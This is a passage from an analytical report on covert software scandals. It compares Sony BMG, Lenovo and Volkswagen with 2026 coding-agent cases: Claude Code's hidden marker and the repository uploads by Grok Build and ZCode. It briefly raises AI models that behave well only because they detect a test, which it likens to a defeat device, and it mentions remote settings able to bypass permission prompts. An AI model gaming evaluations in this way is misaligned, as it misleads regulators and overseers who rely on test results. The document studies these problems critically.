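German courts took much longer. Rupert Stadler, the former head of Audi, confessed, and in 2023 a Munich court gave him a suspended sentence and ordered him to pay €1.1 million. In 2025, after a trial of almost four years, a court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers and employees of fraud. It gave two of them prison terms of several years and the other two suspended sentences. An appeal is pending. The trial of Martin Winterkorn, Volkswagen's chief executive until 2015, began in September 2024, but he had an accident and the court suspended the trial within weeks of its start.

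The last large trial, against six former managers and employees, began in Braunschweig on 24 November 2026. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *VW-Abgasaffäre* reports that prosecutors accuse them of knowing about the illegal software and failing to stop the production and sale of the cars. The court has set more than 150 hearing dates, the last in December 2028, more than thirteen years after the scandal broke.

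By July 2026 Volkswagen had paid over €32 billion in fines and compensation worldwide, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak*. A company can plan for such costs and spread them over its shareholders, but an engineer has to serve a prison sentence personally. The threat of prison might therefore make staff more willing to refuse to take part in cheating. However, the engineers who objected at Volkswagen in 2006 were overruled, and the first prison sentences came eleven years later.

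### Which of these laws reach coding agents?

The FTC Act and the European privacy rules apply to software whether or not it contains an AI model. The repository uploads by Grok Build and ZCode fit the FTC's older theories well. Both products had settings that many users would have thought stopped the collection, but they didn't. After Sears, disclosing the uploads in a sentence in the terms of service would be a weak defence. The uploads also look unfair in the legal sense, because a project's history can contain passwords, users could not avoid an upload they didn't know about, and the agents could work without the uploads.

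Anthropic's hidden marker is a harder case, because nobody has shown that it harmed an innocent customer. To call the omission deceptive, the FTC would have to argue that knowing about the marker would have changed what customers did. Security teams at some companies might say it would have. But under American law, liability depends mainly on consequences, so a company could go to great lengths to hide something trivial without breaking any rule. Grok Build's upload would be much easier to punish, even though it was barely hidden.

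Article 5(3) applies whether or not anyone was harmed, so it might fit the marker better. Claude Code read the computer's time zone and a setting to report on them. Anthropic could reply that catching resellers was necessary to provide the service, but an ordinary customer doesn't need that check to get help with programming. The exception for strictly necessary access would be even harder to use for the repository uploads.

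Most source code is not personal data, but the GDPR is still relevant because Git records the name and email address of everyone who makes a change. A full project history therefore contains personal data about current and former colleagues, many of whom have never used the agent or agreed to its terms. China's privacy law, which covers Zhipu, also requires notice and a legal basis for processing, with fines of up to 5% of the previous year's turnover.

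The Avast order required the deletion of products derived from the data at issue, which could worry AI developers more than a fine. If a company trained a model on code it had collected deceptively, the model would be such a product, and a regulator could ask for its deletion.

The newer AI laws have little to do with telemetry. The EU's AI Act leaves existing privacy law in place. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving it misleading information. The penalty for misleading information is the nearest thing in the Act to a ban on defeat devices, because it could apply to a developer that gave the regulator a specially prepared model.

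California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is narrower. It requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, defined roughly as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An undisclosed upload of someone's code falls far below that threshold. But the law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks. A developer might break it by advertising good results on a test of dangerous behaviour, knowing that its model behaved well only because it detected the test. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which equals Volkswagen's American penalties for every 136 cars.

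## Did users and buyers leave?

A company that gets caught can lose customers as well as pay fines, and one that expected many to leave would have a reason to be honest even where the law is weak. People often say they would leave. *Is There a Cost to Privacy Breaches?* (Acquisti, Friedman and Telang, 2006) cites a survey in which consumers said they would change what they bought after a company exposed their data, but notes that there was little evidence from real markets of anyone doing so. Customers in the earlier software and car scandals mostly stayed too, although some buyers turned away when they learned of the problem just before paying.

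### One album, online and in shops

The clearest example comes from Sony BMG. Mark Russinovich found the rootkit on Van Zant's album *Get Right with the Man*, which had been on sale for about six months. On 2 November 2005, two days after he published his analysis, the album ranked 887th in music sales on Amazon. The next day, after customers had posted warnings in their reviews, it ranked 1,392nd. By the Thanksgiving weekend it had fallen to 25,802nd. Sales barely changed in physical shops, where there were no warnings beside the disc, according to Mulligan and Perzanowski.

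The last Amazon figure exaggerates the effect, because by then Sony BMG was recalling the album and people could not easily buy it. Online shoppers in 2005 were also probably more likely than others to play CDs on a computer, so they had more reason to care. Still, the comparison is for the same album in the same weeks, and the difference fits the idea that people avoid a product if they know about the problem when choosing.

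A fan who wanted a particular album could not buy it from another label. Musicians were also tied to Sony BMG, but some objected. My Morning Jacket published instructions for getting around MediaMax and sent fans more than a hundred home-burned copies of their own album. Trey Anastasio's XCP-protected album came out the day after Russinovich's post, and his manager called the affair "a complete fiasco". Online petitioners called for a boycott of everything Sony made. Mulligan and Perzanowski think the scandal damaged the reputations of Sony BMG and its parent companies, but they say the financial effect is difficult to estimate. The recall and the settlements are the only costs anyone has quantified.

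### Lenovo and Volkswagen after their scandals

Lenovo lost little, if anything, in the wider market. In the second quarter of 2015, the first full quarter after the Superfish story broke, it shipped about 13.4 million PCs, according to the market research company IDC. That was over 7% fewer than a year earlier, but the whole market had shrunk by almost 12%, so Lenovo's share rose slightly to about 20%. It remained the world's largest PC maker. Lenovo could still have lost American consumers without a clear drop in its worldwide total, because it had installed the adware only on some consumer laptops and sells many computers to businesses.

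Volkswagen seems to have suffered far more, but its share price could have fallen just as far if investors had expected no customers to leave. The shares lost about a third of their value, or roughly €25 billion, in the first two trading days after the EPA made the defeat device public. Investors were also guessing at the fines, repairs and lawsuits to come, which have since cost Volkswagen more than €25 billion.

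Volkswagen Group's worldwide deliveries fell by about 2% in 2015. In 2016 they reached a record 10.3 million, and the group overtook Toyota as the world's largest carmaker. Much of that growth came from China, where Volkswagen sold hardly any diesel cars. In the United States, the Volkswagen brand sold about 367,000 cars in 2014 and 323,000 in 2016, a fall of 12%. But it had stopped selling diesels there, which had made up at least a fifth of its American sales. The loss of those models could explain the whole decline, even if no one refused to buy a Volkswagen on principle.

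### Customers who punished the wrong company

The scandal also damaged the reputation of carmakers that had no part in it. In *Firms and Collective Reputation*, Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023) studied the US sales of German manufacturers outside the Volkswagen group. They used difference-in-differences, which meant taking the change in these companies' sales after September 2015 and subtracting the change for comparable non-German companies. If both groups' sales would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the remainder is the effect of the scandal. They combined this with a model of how buyers choose between cars to express the loss of reputation in money.

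They estimate that buyers valued the other German cars $2,057 less on average, and that this reduced annual sales by 34.6%.

In an earlier working paper, Bachmann and colleagues estimated that BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart together lost sales of about 105,000 vehicles, worth $5.2 billion. They attributed most of the loss to damage to the reputation of German carmakers in general. Buyers also turned away from diesel, which added to the loss, but some people who would have bought a Volkswagen bought a BMW or a Mercedes-Benz instead, which offset part of it.

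The direction of this effect is more believable than its size. BMW and Mercedes-Benz together sold only about 5% fewer cars in America in 2016 than in 2015. If the scandal cut their sales by 34.6%, their sales without it would have risen by more than 40% in a market that was hardly growing.

Even a much smaller spillover weakens the idea that customers will keep companies honest. An honest company should gain when a rival gets caught cheating, but it may lose instead if customers conclude that the whole industry cheats. Similarly, Mulligan and Perzanowski report that Sony BMG's rootkit made customers more suspicious of copy-protection software in general, and that the company's competitors had to rethink their own plans.

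### What investors expect

Sales figures for a single product are often secret, so many researchers look at share prices. They usually do an event study, which compares a company's share price after news with the price they would expect without it. Suppose a company's shares usually rise 1.2% when the market rises 1%. On the day of a scandal, the market rises 1% but the shares rise only 0.8%. The difference, −0.4%, is the abnormal return, and researchers attribute it to the news.

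Acquisti and colleagues did this for 79 data breaches at listed American companies between 2000 and March 2006. They used about 90 trading days before each breach to work out how the shares normally moved with the market. The table shows the sum of the average abnormal returns from the day of the announcement.

| Period | Total abnormal return |
|---|---|
| Day of the announcement | −0.41% |
| To the next day | −0.58% |
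| To two days after | −0.46% |
| To five days after | +0.21% |
| To ten days after | +1.30% |

Only the first two figures are statistically significant. Even on the first day, about four companies in ten did better than expected. The average loss in value was only about $10 million, because some of the largest companies lost little. Large breaches seemed to hurt share prices more. In the nine cases that affected over 500,000 people, shares fell by an average of 2.7% on the day.

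Other studies differ on whether there is any effect. Kannan, Rees and Sridhar (2007), in *Market Reactions to Information Security Breach Announcements*, found no significant loss, even when they examined types of breach and company separately. Sinanaj, Cziesla and colleagues, in *NSA Revelations of Privacy Breaches*, found that investors reacted badly between June 2013 and March 2014 to news of surveillance by the US National Security Agency.

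Most of these studies provide little evidence about dishonesty. Of the 79 breaches, 24 came from poor security practices, 18 from stolen computers or other equipment and 12 from lost data, all of which are failures of competence. Acquisti and colleagues also mention a few companies that misused data on purpose. In 1999, RealNetworks admitted that its music player monitored what people listened to, which its privacy policy had not mentioned, and faced a public outcry. The advertising company DoubleClick lost 20% of its market value in March 2000, when people objected to its plan to link their web browsing to records of their offline purchases. But the dot-com bubble also began to burst that month, so the privacy complaints may explain only part of the fall.

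A share price also measures expected profit, not trust. If investors correctly predict that angry customers will keep buying, the price will barely move.

### Why people stay

Many customers have already paid by the time a scandal breaks. Lenovo laptop owners could remove Superfish in a few minutes with a free tool, while replacing the laptop would have cost hundreds of dollars. An owner who wanted to punish Lenovo had to remember the scandal when they next bought a laptop, perhaps years later.

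Customers may also stay because changing supplier is a nuisance. Acquisti and colleagues found that retailers' shares fell 1.6% on the day of a breach, while those of financial companies hardly moved. They suggest that shoppers can change shops more easily than bank customers can move their accounts. That is plausible, but the sample had only 14 retailers, and the difference was no longer significant once they controlled for other factors.

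Leaving also makes sense only if there is a better alternative. A Vizio owner who switched to Samsung or LG would have chosen a brand that Texas later sued over the same practice. Developers face the same problem with coding agents, although they can install a new one in minutes. A developer who switched from Claude Code to Grok Build on 1 July 2026 because of Claude Code's hidden marker would have learned less than two weeks later that Grok Build was uploading whole repositories.

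Most important, customers usually can't see any harm to react to. The victim may not be a customer at all, as with the former colleagues named in an uploaded project history. Acquisti and colleagues make a related point about companies that hold data on people they never deal with, who therefore have nothing to cancel.

### Apologising for a mistake and for a lie

Companies that want to regain trust have to decide what to say. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, tested two responses, an apology and a denial, on 200 business students. The students played managers hiring a tax accountant and watched a recorded interview in which the interviewer said that the applicant's former employer had accused her of understating a client's income on a tax return.

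The researchers varied the accusation and the applicant's response. Half the students heard that she had not known the tax rules well enough, a competence violation. The rest heard that she had filed the false return on purpose, an integrity violation. She then either apologised, accepted responsibility and promised it would not happen again, or denied the accusation and blamed office politics.

The apology generally worked better when the accusation was about competence, and the denial worked better when it was about integrity. This pattern appeared in how honest the students thought the applicant was, whether they would hire her and how much responsibility they would give her. It did not appear in how competent they thought she was or in a general measure of their willingness to rely on her.

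Kim and colleagues explain the difference by what people infer from a single act. Even a good accountant sometimes makes mistakes, so people infer little about her ability from one error, and an apology suggests that she will take more care. But most people believe that an honest accountant would never file a false return on purpose. They take one deliberate lie as proof that she is dishonest, and honest behaviour afterwards does little to change their minds, because dishonest people also behave honestly when it suits them. An apology for a lie therefore confirms her dishonesty, which gives people a reason to doubt her promise to change. Kurt Dirks, one of the researchers, says in WashU's *Removing the shadow of suspicion* that people give the original act more weight than any later repentance.

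In a second experiment, after the interview, 444 students read an official ruling that the applicant was guilty or innocent. In general, a denial followed by proof of guilt damaged trust more than an apology would have. But when the accusation was of deliberate wrongdoing, the guilty applicant who had denied it did hardly any worse on most measures than the one who had admitted it. Kim and colleagues call this irrational and suggest that managers should reward honesty more. The result gives a company that has been caught an incentive to try a denial first.

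The two versions of the accusation differed only in the reason given for the same incorrect tax return, and that reason determined which answer worked. This helps explain why companies argue so hard that a covert behaviour was an oversight or a misunderstanding. If people accept that, an apology can help. A company that scrambled a list or gave its files false names will struggle to make that argument.

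### Does the result hold for companies?

*Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt* (Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis, 2017) repeated the test with an invented Swedish energy company instead of an applicant in a video. In the study, 282 students at Lund University read newspaper articles about executives accused of bribing foreign officials. In one version, the evidence was weak, and everyone who had supposedly taken a bribe denied it. In the other, a hidden camera had filmed an Indian official taking money from one of the company's executives. The company then either apologised or denied everything.

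The researchers expected denial to work only when the evidence was weak. But even with the film, students who read the denial rated the company higher on integrity and concern for others than students who read the apology did. The two groups found the company equally competent and were equally willing to trust it.

The other half of the original result, that an apology works better than a denial after a mistake, has held up well. Maliqi, Lalot and Quiamzade found it again in a preregistered study of 204 employees in Switzerland, *Of first impressions, shattered trust, and apology*. The apology kept its advantage after participants received further good news about the applicant.

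Jonathan Bundy and two colleagues studied real companies, collecting 241 cases of accidental accounting errors, which they treated as failures of capability, and 74 environmental fines of at least $50,000, which they treated as failures of character. They measured how the 50 largest American newspapers wrote about each company over the next seven days. An apology helped only when the company's capability was in doubt. In *When companies say 'sorry,' it doesn't always help their reputation* (2021), Bundy tells ASU News that he finds the results depressing because people say they want apologies and then punish companies for making them. The categories are rough, since carelessness can also lead to an environmental fine, and a week of newspaper coverage is a poor guide to what customers do over the following years.

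The question is not settled. Hornsey, Chapman and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about companies in *Corporate apologies are effective because reform signals are weighted more heavily than culpability signals* (2024). They argue that a company that apologizes admits fault but also tells people it will change, and that people care more about the change than the admission.

For covert software, denial is riskier than these experiments suggest. The students in Lund saw the evidence and the denial within a few minutes, and nobody followed up with them. A company that denies what its program does may be contradicted by a recording of the program's traffic the next day, then by an analysis of the code, then by internal documents that a regulator can demand. Sony BMG, Lenovo and Volkswagen all had to withdraw statements. Each withdrawal gives people another false statement to judge the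 company by, and the experiments tested only one.

Bundy also thinks a company that denies everything may suffer for it later. He advises companies to combine an apology with specific changes, as Nike did when it took responsibility for sweatshop labour and reformed, after first blaming its suppliers. Zhipu, with its published code and outside checks, came closer to this advice than the other developers of coding agents. But an apology helps less when the explanation given with it does not fit the evidence.

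The researchers in these studies found no statement that reliably restored all the lost trust. Kim and colleagues compared their results with ratings from a separate group of 71 students, who had rated the applicant before and immediately after the accusation. Both answers restored some of the lost trust, but it generally stayed below its level before the accusation.

### Alibaba's ban on Claude Code

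At least one large organisation told its staff to stop using a coding agent. On 3 July 2026, three days after Claude Code's hidden marker became public, news broke that Alibaba would ban the program from 10 July. The Next Web's *Alibaba bans Claude Code after Anthropic is caught tracking Chinese users* (2026) reported an internal notice saying that the company had added Claude Code to a list of "high-risk software with security vulnerabilities". In Reuters' *Alibaba to ban Claude Code in workplace over alleged backdoor risks*, Baptista and Pan (2026) confirmed the ban through a source. An insider told Caixin that employees would also have to uninstall Anthropic's models and other agent products (*Alibaba Bans Staff From Using Anthropic AI Tools Over Security Concerns*, 2026).

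Alibaba may have had reasons besides a breach of trust to ban Claude Code. It competes with Anthropic through its Qwen models, and it told staff to use its own coding agent, Qoder, instead. The two companies were also already in a dispute. On 10 June, Anthropic wrote to leaders of the US Senate Banking Committee, accusing operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory of distilling Claude by using nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts to make 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Alibaba denied wrongdoing. After the letter, Anthropic cut off many Chinese users without notice, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba bans Anthropic's Claude Code after an alleged hidden China-detection backdoor*.

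Alibaba's staff were not supposed to have Claude Code even before the ban, because Anthropic does not serve Chinese-owned companies. The ban therefore probably drove away few customers that Anthropic wanted to keep.

The timing and scope of the ban also suggest that the marker was not the only reason for it. Anthropic had already removed the marker by 3 July, and the marker had been only in Claude Code, but Alibaba reportedly told staff to uninstall the models too. Still, a company that has just discovered one hidden signal may reasonably worry about others, and the marker's built-in list reportedly included Alibaba's addresses. Lizzi Lee, of the Asia Society Policy Institute, told The Next Web it was unsurprising that big Chinese companies would not want employees using a tool that could detect them.

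Both motives probably contributed, but the ban can't show how much each one mattered. A similar decision by a company with no AI models to sell and no dispute with Anthropic would be better evidence of lost trust.

Unlike an individual's decision to stop using a product, Alibaba's ban applied to everyone at the company, including people who liked Claude Code or had never heard of the marker. Large companies also employ security staff who can record traffic and read code, so they are better placed than most customers to find out what a program does. If buyers do punish AI developers for covert behaviour, company security departments will probably do more of the punishing than individual subscribers.

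### Trust in the answers and trust in the company

Surveys often ask people whether they trust AI, a question that combines trust in ability with trust in integrity. A developer may doubt that an agent writes correct code, or that the company behind it is truthful about what it collects.

In the 2025 developer survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 46% of respondents distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33% trusted it, including only 3% who trusted it highly. Yet 84% were using such tools or planned to. An unreliable agent can still save a programmer time, because the programmer can read the code it produces, run it and throw it away if it fails.

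Programmers can guard against bad code by testing it, but they have no check that simple against a dishonest company. Tests don't reveal what the client sent while the agent was writing the code. The high level of use in the Stack Overflow survey therefore doesn't show whether programmers believe the AI developers' privacy promises.

The Pew Research Center came closer to the second question in an April 2025 report. It found that 59% of American adults, and 55% of the AI experts it surveyed, had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. But "responsibly" covers much more than honesty, so someone could give that answer because they worry about jobs or dangerous weapons, even if they believe everything in a company's privacy policy.

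Both surveys predate the coding-agent scandals of 2026, so they can't show how the scandals affected trust. They do show that distrust was already common, which may be one reason for customers to stay. Someone who never expected much honesty from AI companies has less to be disappointed by and less reason to think another company will be better.

Growth in the number of users would not prove that a scandal did no harm either. In a fast-growing market, a product can lose many of its existing customers and still report a record year, much as Volkswagen did in 2016, helped by buyers in China. It is more useful to compare companies affected by a scandal with similar companies that were not, as Bachmann and colleagues did for cars. This would be hard to do well for coding agents, because so many of the main products had their own scandals within a few months.

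## How far do the earlier cases predict what AI developers will do?

Companies have responded to covert software scandals in much the same way for twenty years, and the AI developers caught in 2026 mostly followed the pattern. The older cases are therefore a fair guide to how a developer will respond once exposed, but a poor one to how often developers ship covert behaviour, because nobody can count the cases that stayed hidden.

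### Eleven cases side by side

The detection lag for Claude Code's hidden marker is 89 days, from 2 April to 30 June 2026. Grok Build's lag of 58 days is a maximum, because xAI hasn't said which versions uploaded repositories. It runs from 15 May, when *xAI launches Grok Build coding agent for developers* (Çelebi, 2026) reported the launch, to cereblab's publication. At first only subscribers to a $300-a-month plan could use Grok Build, so few outsiders could examine it. Some start dates for the older cases are also approximate.

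| Case | Motive | Detection lag | Who found it | First statement | Time to a fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony BMG's XCP (2005) | Limit copying | 7–8 months | Windows expert testing a rootkit detector | The software was "not malicious" | Days for a partial patch, longer for a safe uninstaller |
| Sears (2007) | Market research | About 8 months | Researcher at a software company | Sears described the tracking thoroughly | About 2 months |
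| Lenovo (2015) | Advertising | About 6 months | Google engineer | No evidence of security problems | 2 days |
| Volkswagen (2015) | Pass tests cheaply | Over 6 years | University engineers, then regulators | Technical issues (to regulators) | Over a year |
| Vizio (2015) | Sell viewing data | 11–22 months | Journalist | The data identified nobody | Settlement after 15 months |
| Avast (2019) | Sell browsing data | About 4 years | Software developer, then journalists | The extension needed the data | About 3 months |
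| Meta's local ports (2025) | Link browsing to accounts | About 9 months | University researchers | A "potential miscommunication" with Google | Same day |
| Honey (2025) | Keep commissions | About 6 years or more | YouTuber and a fraud researcher | The code "no longer has an impact" | Unclear |
| Claude Code (2026) | Catch resellers and distillation | 89 days | Two developers | It was "an experiment" against abuse | 1 day |
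| Grok Build (2026) | Unexplained | At most about 58 days | Independent researcher | Users could opt out of storage | 1 day |
| ZCode (2026) | Disputed | About 2 months | Paying user clearing a disk | An apology that blamed a default setting | 1 day |

Even the shortest lag before discovery in the older cases, Lenovo's six months, was about twice Claude Code's. Outsiders may have become quicker at finding covert behaviour, but the comparison is unfair because newer products have had less time to produce long lags. The product in which cereblab found an upload was two months old, so the lag could not have been longer than that. If an agent launched in mid-2026 contains something that takes as long to find as Vizio's tracking did, it will come to light in 2027 or 2028, and the average lag for AI developers will rise.

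### Five predictions that could fail

The older cases suggest five predictions about the next developer that ships something covert.

| Prediction | It fails if | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders expose it | The company discloses it first | True in all three cases |
| They find it by chance | They were checking what the program does with users' data | True of ZCode, false of the other two |
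| The first statement stresses the purpose or plays down the harm | The company says at once what it collected, from whom, and why it kept quiet | True in all three |
| The company stops within a week of exposure | The behaviour continues for longer | True in all three |
| Penalties take more than a year | An authority imposes one sooner | Too early to judge |

Only one of the three discoveries in 2026 was accidental. ferstar came across the behaviour by luck when short of space on a 256 GB laptop, but cereblab was looking on purpose, and so was Thereallo, who wrote, "I was inspecting Claude Code for privacy reasons." Huxiu calls all three discoveries accidental and traces the one in Claude Code to the leak of its source code in March. But Anthropic leaked that code before it released the earliest version in which anyone has reported the marker, and the people who copied the code in March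 did not report one.

The prediction about first statements came true, but it was an easy one because almost any press statement contains a reason or a reassurance. Anthropic focused on the marker's purpose and upcoming removal, as 屠 observed in *偷藏3个月，Anthropic删除识别“中国AI”的隐藏代码* (2026). Arize's *Is your coding agent uploading all your code?* notes that xAI answered on X and issued no security advisory. Zhipu apologised, but described the upload as a side effect of a useful feature.

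The 2026 cases count against a stronger version of the prediction, which is that the company will first deny something it later has to admit, as Sony BMG, Lenovo and Volkswagen did. Some of what xAI and Zhipu said was misleading, but none of the three developers denied that its program did what the researchers had found.

There are two likely reasons. First, Sony BMG and Lenovo had bought their covert software from small suppliers, and their spokespeople may not have known what was in it. The AI developers' own engineers built theirs. Second, denial was riskier for the AI developers. Volkswagen could blame technical problems for eighteen months because few people had the equipment to test a car on the road, and road tests did not show the cause of the results. cereblab published instructions that let anyone with a laptop and a Grok account repeat its test the same evening.

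The quick fixes offer limited reassurance, because speed in the older cases seems to have depended on what the company would lose by stopping. Vizio and Avast were selling the data, and Volkswagen could not pass the emissions test without its defeat device. All three took months or years to stop. Lenovo, which had already decided to drop Superfish, acted within days. Meta doesn't fit this explanation well. It stopped linking people's browsing to their accounts the same day, though the practice was presumably valuable to its advertising business.

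Anthropic, xAI and Zhipu lost little by stopping, because they could all keep selling their agents without the covert part. If this explanation is right, a developer would be slower to give up covert collection that was improving its models. ByteDance gave one example of a slow response in 2025, when it answered the complaint about Trae's telemetry by rewriting the label beside the switch.

A fix also stops only future harm. Axios points out that developers whose repositories contained passwords or access keys might have to replace them all, however quickly xAI acted.

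The fastest federal settlement in the older privacy cases came 15 months after exposure. By early December 2026, the marker had been public for just over five months, and less than three had passed since ferstar's post about ZCode. A fine over the marker before July 2027 would refute the prediction about penalties. It could come from outside the United States. According to The Next Web, the Chinese security company Huorong said that the marker raised concerns about compliance with cross-border data rules. Customers may also act before regulators do. Nearly 400 developers had joined groups seeking redress from Zhipu within days, according to a press report that 古月 cites.

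### The cases nobody found

The first table includes only cases that somebody exposed. This does little to weaken the predictions about statements and fixes, which concern only what happens after exposure. But it makes the prediction about outsiders nearly impossible to refute, because the table leaves out companies that announced a function before release and companies that were never caught.

The exposed cases are probably also clumsier than the hidden ones, because a covert function that works smoothly and sends little leaves fewer clues. ZCode's archive was too large to upload, so it stayed on ferstar's disk. If the upload had worked, ferstar might never have noticed. John Guarino traced Sony BMG's rootkit because deleting its files disabled his customers' CD drives. cereblab found that Grok's waiting uploads could grow to tens of gigabytes and fill the disk, which somebody would eventually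 have noticed.

Economists who study fraud have the same difficulty. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how much fraud normally stays hidden by studying companies that were forced to change auditors. In late 2001 an accounting scandal destroyed the energy company Enron, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, soon collapsed too. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large listed American companies, which now had to find new auditors. The new auditors were afraid of taking on another fraudulent client, and journalists and investors began searching the same companies for scandals.

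The estimate takes three steps:

1. Assume that Andersen's clients had committed fraud as often as other companies before the collapse. Dyck and colleagues compared the two groups on eight measures and found no sign that Andersen's clients were worse.
2. Assume that the extra scrutiny then exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients.
3. Divide the rate of exposed fraud at other companies by the rate at the former clients. The result is the share of fraud that comes to light under normal scrutiny.

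For example, if investigators exposed fraud at 1% of other companies and 3% of Andersen's former clients, normal scrutiny would expose one fraud in three. The real figures were close to that. Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, counting frauds that began before December 2001 and came out by the end of 2003. They estimate that 33% of frauds normally come to light (95% confidence interval: 24% to 45%).

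From 2004 to 2006, after the special attention had faded, the two groups did not differ significantly, which supports the first assumption. The second assumption is too optimistic because even determined auditors miss things, so the true share is probably below 33%.

Applied to the three AI developers caught in 2026, the estimate gives:

3 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 9 developers in total

9 − 3 = 6 not yet caught

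With the ends of the confidence interval, the total is between about 7 and 12, which leaves 4 to 9 undiscovered.

This shows only how large the hidden part could be, because the 33% comes from a very different setting. Dyck and colleagues studied misleading financial reports by companies with more than $750 million in assets. Outsiders may find a larger share of covert software than of fraud, because they can record what a program sends from their own computer but can't inspect a company's accounts. But investigators had about two years to find the frauds, and most of the coding agents had been on sale for much less time. The estimate also multiplies only three cases, and the confidence interval doesn't account for the role of chance in finding three rather than one or five.

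The method may be more useful here than the number, because coding agents went through a smaller version of the scrutiny that followed Andersen's collapse. After the marker and then Grok Build's uploads became public, people started examining rival products. cereblab, for example, tested Claude Code and Codex and found no repository uploads. If uploads as large as Grok's were common among the leading agents, testers would have had a good chance of finding another in July 2026. The same tests could easily have missed a signal as small as three yes-or-no answers.

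Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI agents, also compared five coding agents that month by reading their documentation. This method could reveal unwelcome policies but not covert behaviour.

### Companies that told people first

The table also leaves out companies that behaved well, since disclosure rarely makes news. Cursor, for example, also uploads code. When a user turns on indexing, Cursor sends the project to its servers in pieces, converts the pieces into numbers used to search the code, and then discards the readable text. Cursor documents this, and Arize calls it "a feature, not a security incident". Grok Build and ZCode would have been much less controversial if they had offered their uploads on the same terms.

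GitHub announced in March 2026 that from 24 April it would train models on the conversations and code snippets of individual Copilot users unless they opted out. Customers who disliked the policy could leave before it took effect. Anthropic and OpenAI have also voluntarily published evidence that their models behaved better in situations they identified as possible tests.

The same company can disclose some things well and others badly. Pye could find no explanation for much of Cursor's other telemetry, and Anthropic disclosed its models' awareness of being tested months before it hid the marker. A single function is therefore too little evidence to classify a developer as honest or dishonest.

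A fairer way to estimate how common covert behaviour is would be to choose the products first and then see how many turn out to have it. Pye's seven coding agents come close to such a sample, because he chose them in 2025, before the scandals of 2026. One of them, Claude Code, later turned out to contain something its developer had deliberately disguised. Cursor's unexplained telemetry could count as a second case. Seven products are too few for a reliable rate, and the others may contain things nobody has found, but one or two in seven is a better starting estimate than a table in which every company is guilty.

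Some accusations were also wrong. Carrier IQ was mostly right when it denied recording keystrokes, and Anthropic's critics exaggerated when they spoke of a backdoor and spyware. A company that plays down the harm after an exposure is following the usual pattern, but it may also be telling the truth, and readers can't tell from its statement alone.

### What is different about coding agents

Sony BMG could not change a disc after selling it, so anyone who finds an old copy can still examine XCP. But a coding agent's developer can change the program's behaviour overnight. xAI stopped Grok Build's uploads with a server-side switch, so anyone who first tested the program two days after cereblab's post would have found no uploads. cereblab's evidence lasted because it included saved copies of the uploaded repositories.

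Zhipu had similar control. According to Huxiu, the developer Feng Ruohang found that ZCode requested upload permission from the server every time the user sent a prompt, and collected the project only if the server granted it. Zhipu could have stopped the collection before anyone noticed, or limited it to certain customers. Huxiu also reports that people who read Claude Code's leaked source found that the program fetched settings from Anthropic every hour, including some that could shut it down or bypass permission prompts. That doesn't show that Anthropic misused these settings.

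Remote control has some precedent, since Vizio added tracking to televisions that people already owned. But it makes two of the measurements in the first table less reliable. A lag will be wrong if the company switched the behaviour on and off during that time, and a one-day fix may last only until the company changes the setting back.

The wide access that agents need also makes covert behaviour harder to recognise. A music CD has no reason to install a driver, so finding one is suspicious in itself. With a coding agent, an investigator has to show that it sent more than the task required. Thereallo argues that a program with this much access "should be boring". Malwarebytes similarly argues that developers who accept the risk expect bugs and perhaps some telemetry, but not a hidden channel.

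However, software is becoming easier to inspect. Taking a program apart used to take a specialist days, but AI models can now do much of the work. Elastic, a security software company, tested models on deliberately scrambled programs. Each model had its own Windows machine and a professional tool for analysing programs, and a supervising model could stop any that were making no progress. With a similar setup, one person could check every new version of an agent, which would make it harder to hide a function for years as Honey did.

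AI inspection probably doesn't explain the short lags of 2026. cereblab relied mainly on an ordinary intercepting proxy and text searches, methods that researchers could have used against Carrier IQ. Models also can't read code that stays on the company's servers. The best models for examining a coding agent may come from the company that made it or from a direct competitor.

AI developers also present themselves differently from record companies. Anthropic in particular sells its products partly on safety, so it should have more to lose from a scandal. But Avast sold protection from online tracking while a subsidiary sold its customers' browsing histories. A reputation for protecting people does not rule out covert behaviour, and may even delay its discovery if customers see less need to check.

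A sense of mission can also be a motive for secrecy. Anthropic describes reseller networks that mix distillation traffic with ordinary customers' requests to avoid detection, including one that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. People who see themselves as defending national security against such opponents may find it easier to justify hiding a countermeasure from everybody, and Sony BMG had fairly similar reasons for hiding its copy protection.

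### Does reputation keep companies honest?

One reason for optimism is that all three developers stopped within a day or so of exposure, before any regulator had penalised them. xAI published Grok Build's source code three days after cereblab's post. Zhipu brought in two outside organisations to check its systems and promised rewards to people who report security problems. Companies don't usually take such steps unless they expect distrust to harm their business.

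Some customers reacted. 古月 reports that the founder of a technology company with a dozen or so employees made Zhipu's model the company's main one in August, but banned all staff from using ZCode after the exposure. This is better evidence of lost trust than Alibaba's ban on Claude Code, because there is no sign that the founder had a rival product to promote. Investors were less troubled. Zhipu's shares fell by more than 5% during trading on 21 September but closed the day higher.

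A pessimist would reply that all this happened after exposure, and that a scandal at one company does little to change what the next one does. Television makers kept tracking viewers after Vizio's settlement, and Cummins kept its defeat devices after Volkswagen's scandal. The 2026 cases test this better because they came so close together. Zhipu launched ZCode within days of the news about Grok Build. Its engineers had two months to see what had happened to xAI for uploading whole repositories and to turn off their own upload, but they reduced the upload's memory use instead.

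Anthropic also had a warning in April, when Alexander Hanff publicly complained about Claude Desktop's undisclosed browser files. The company had only just released the marker in Claude Code, and it left the marker there until the end of June. Different teams may have been responsible, and the engineer who worked on the marker said they had meant to remove it, but the complaint gave Anthropic an obvious reason to look for other undisclosed software.

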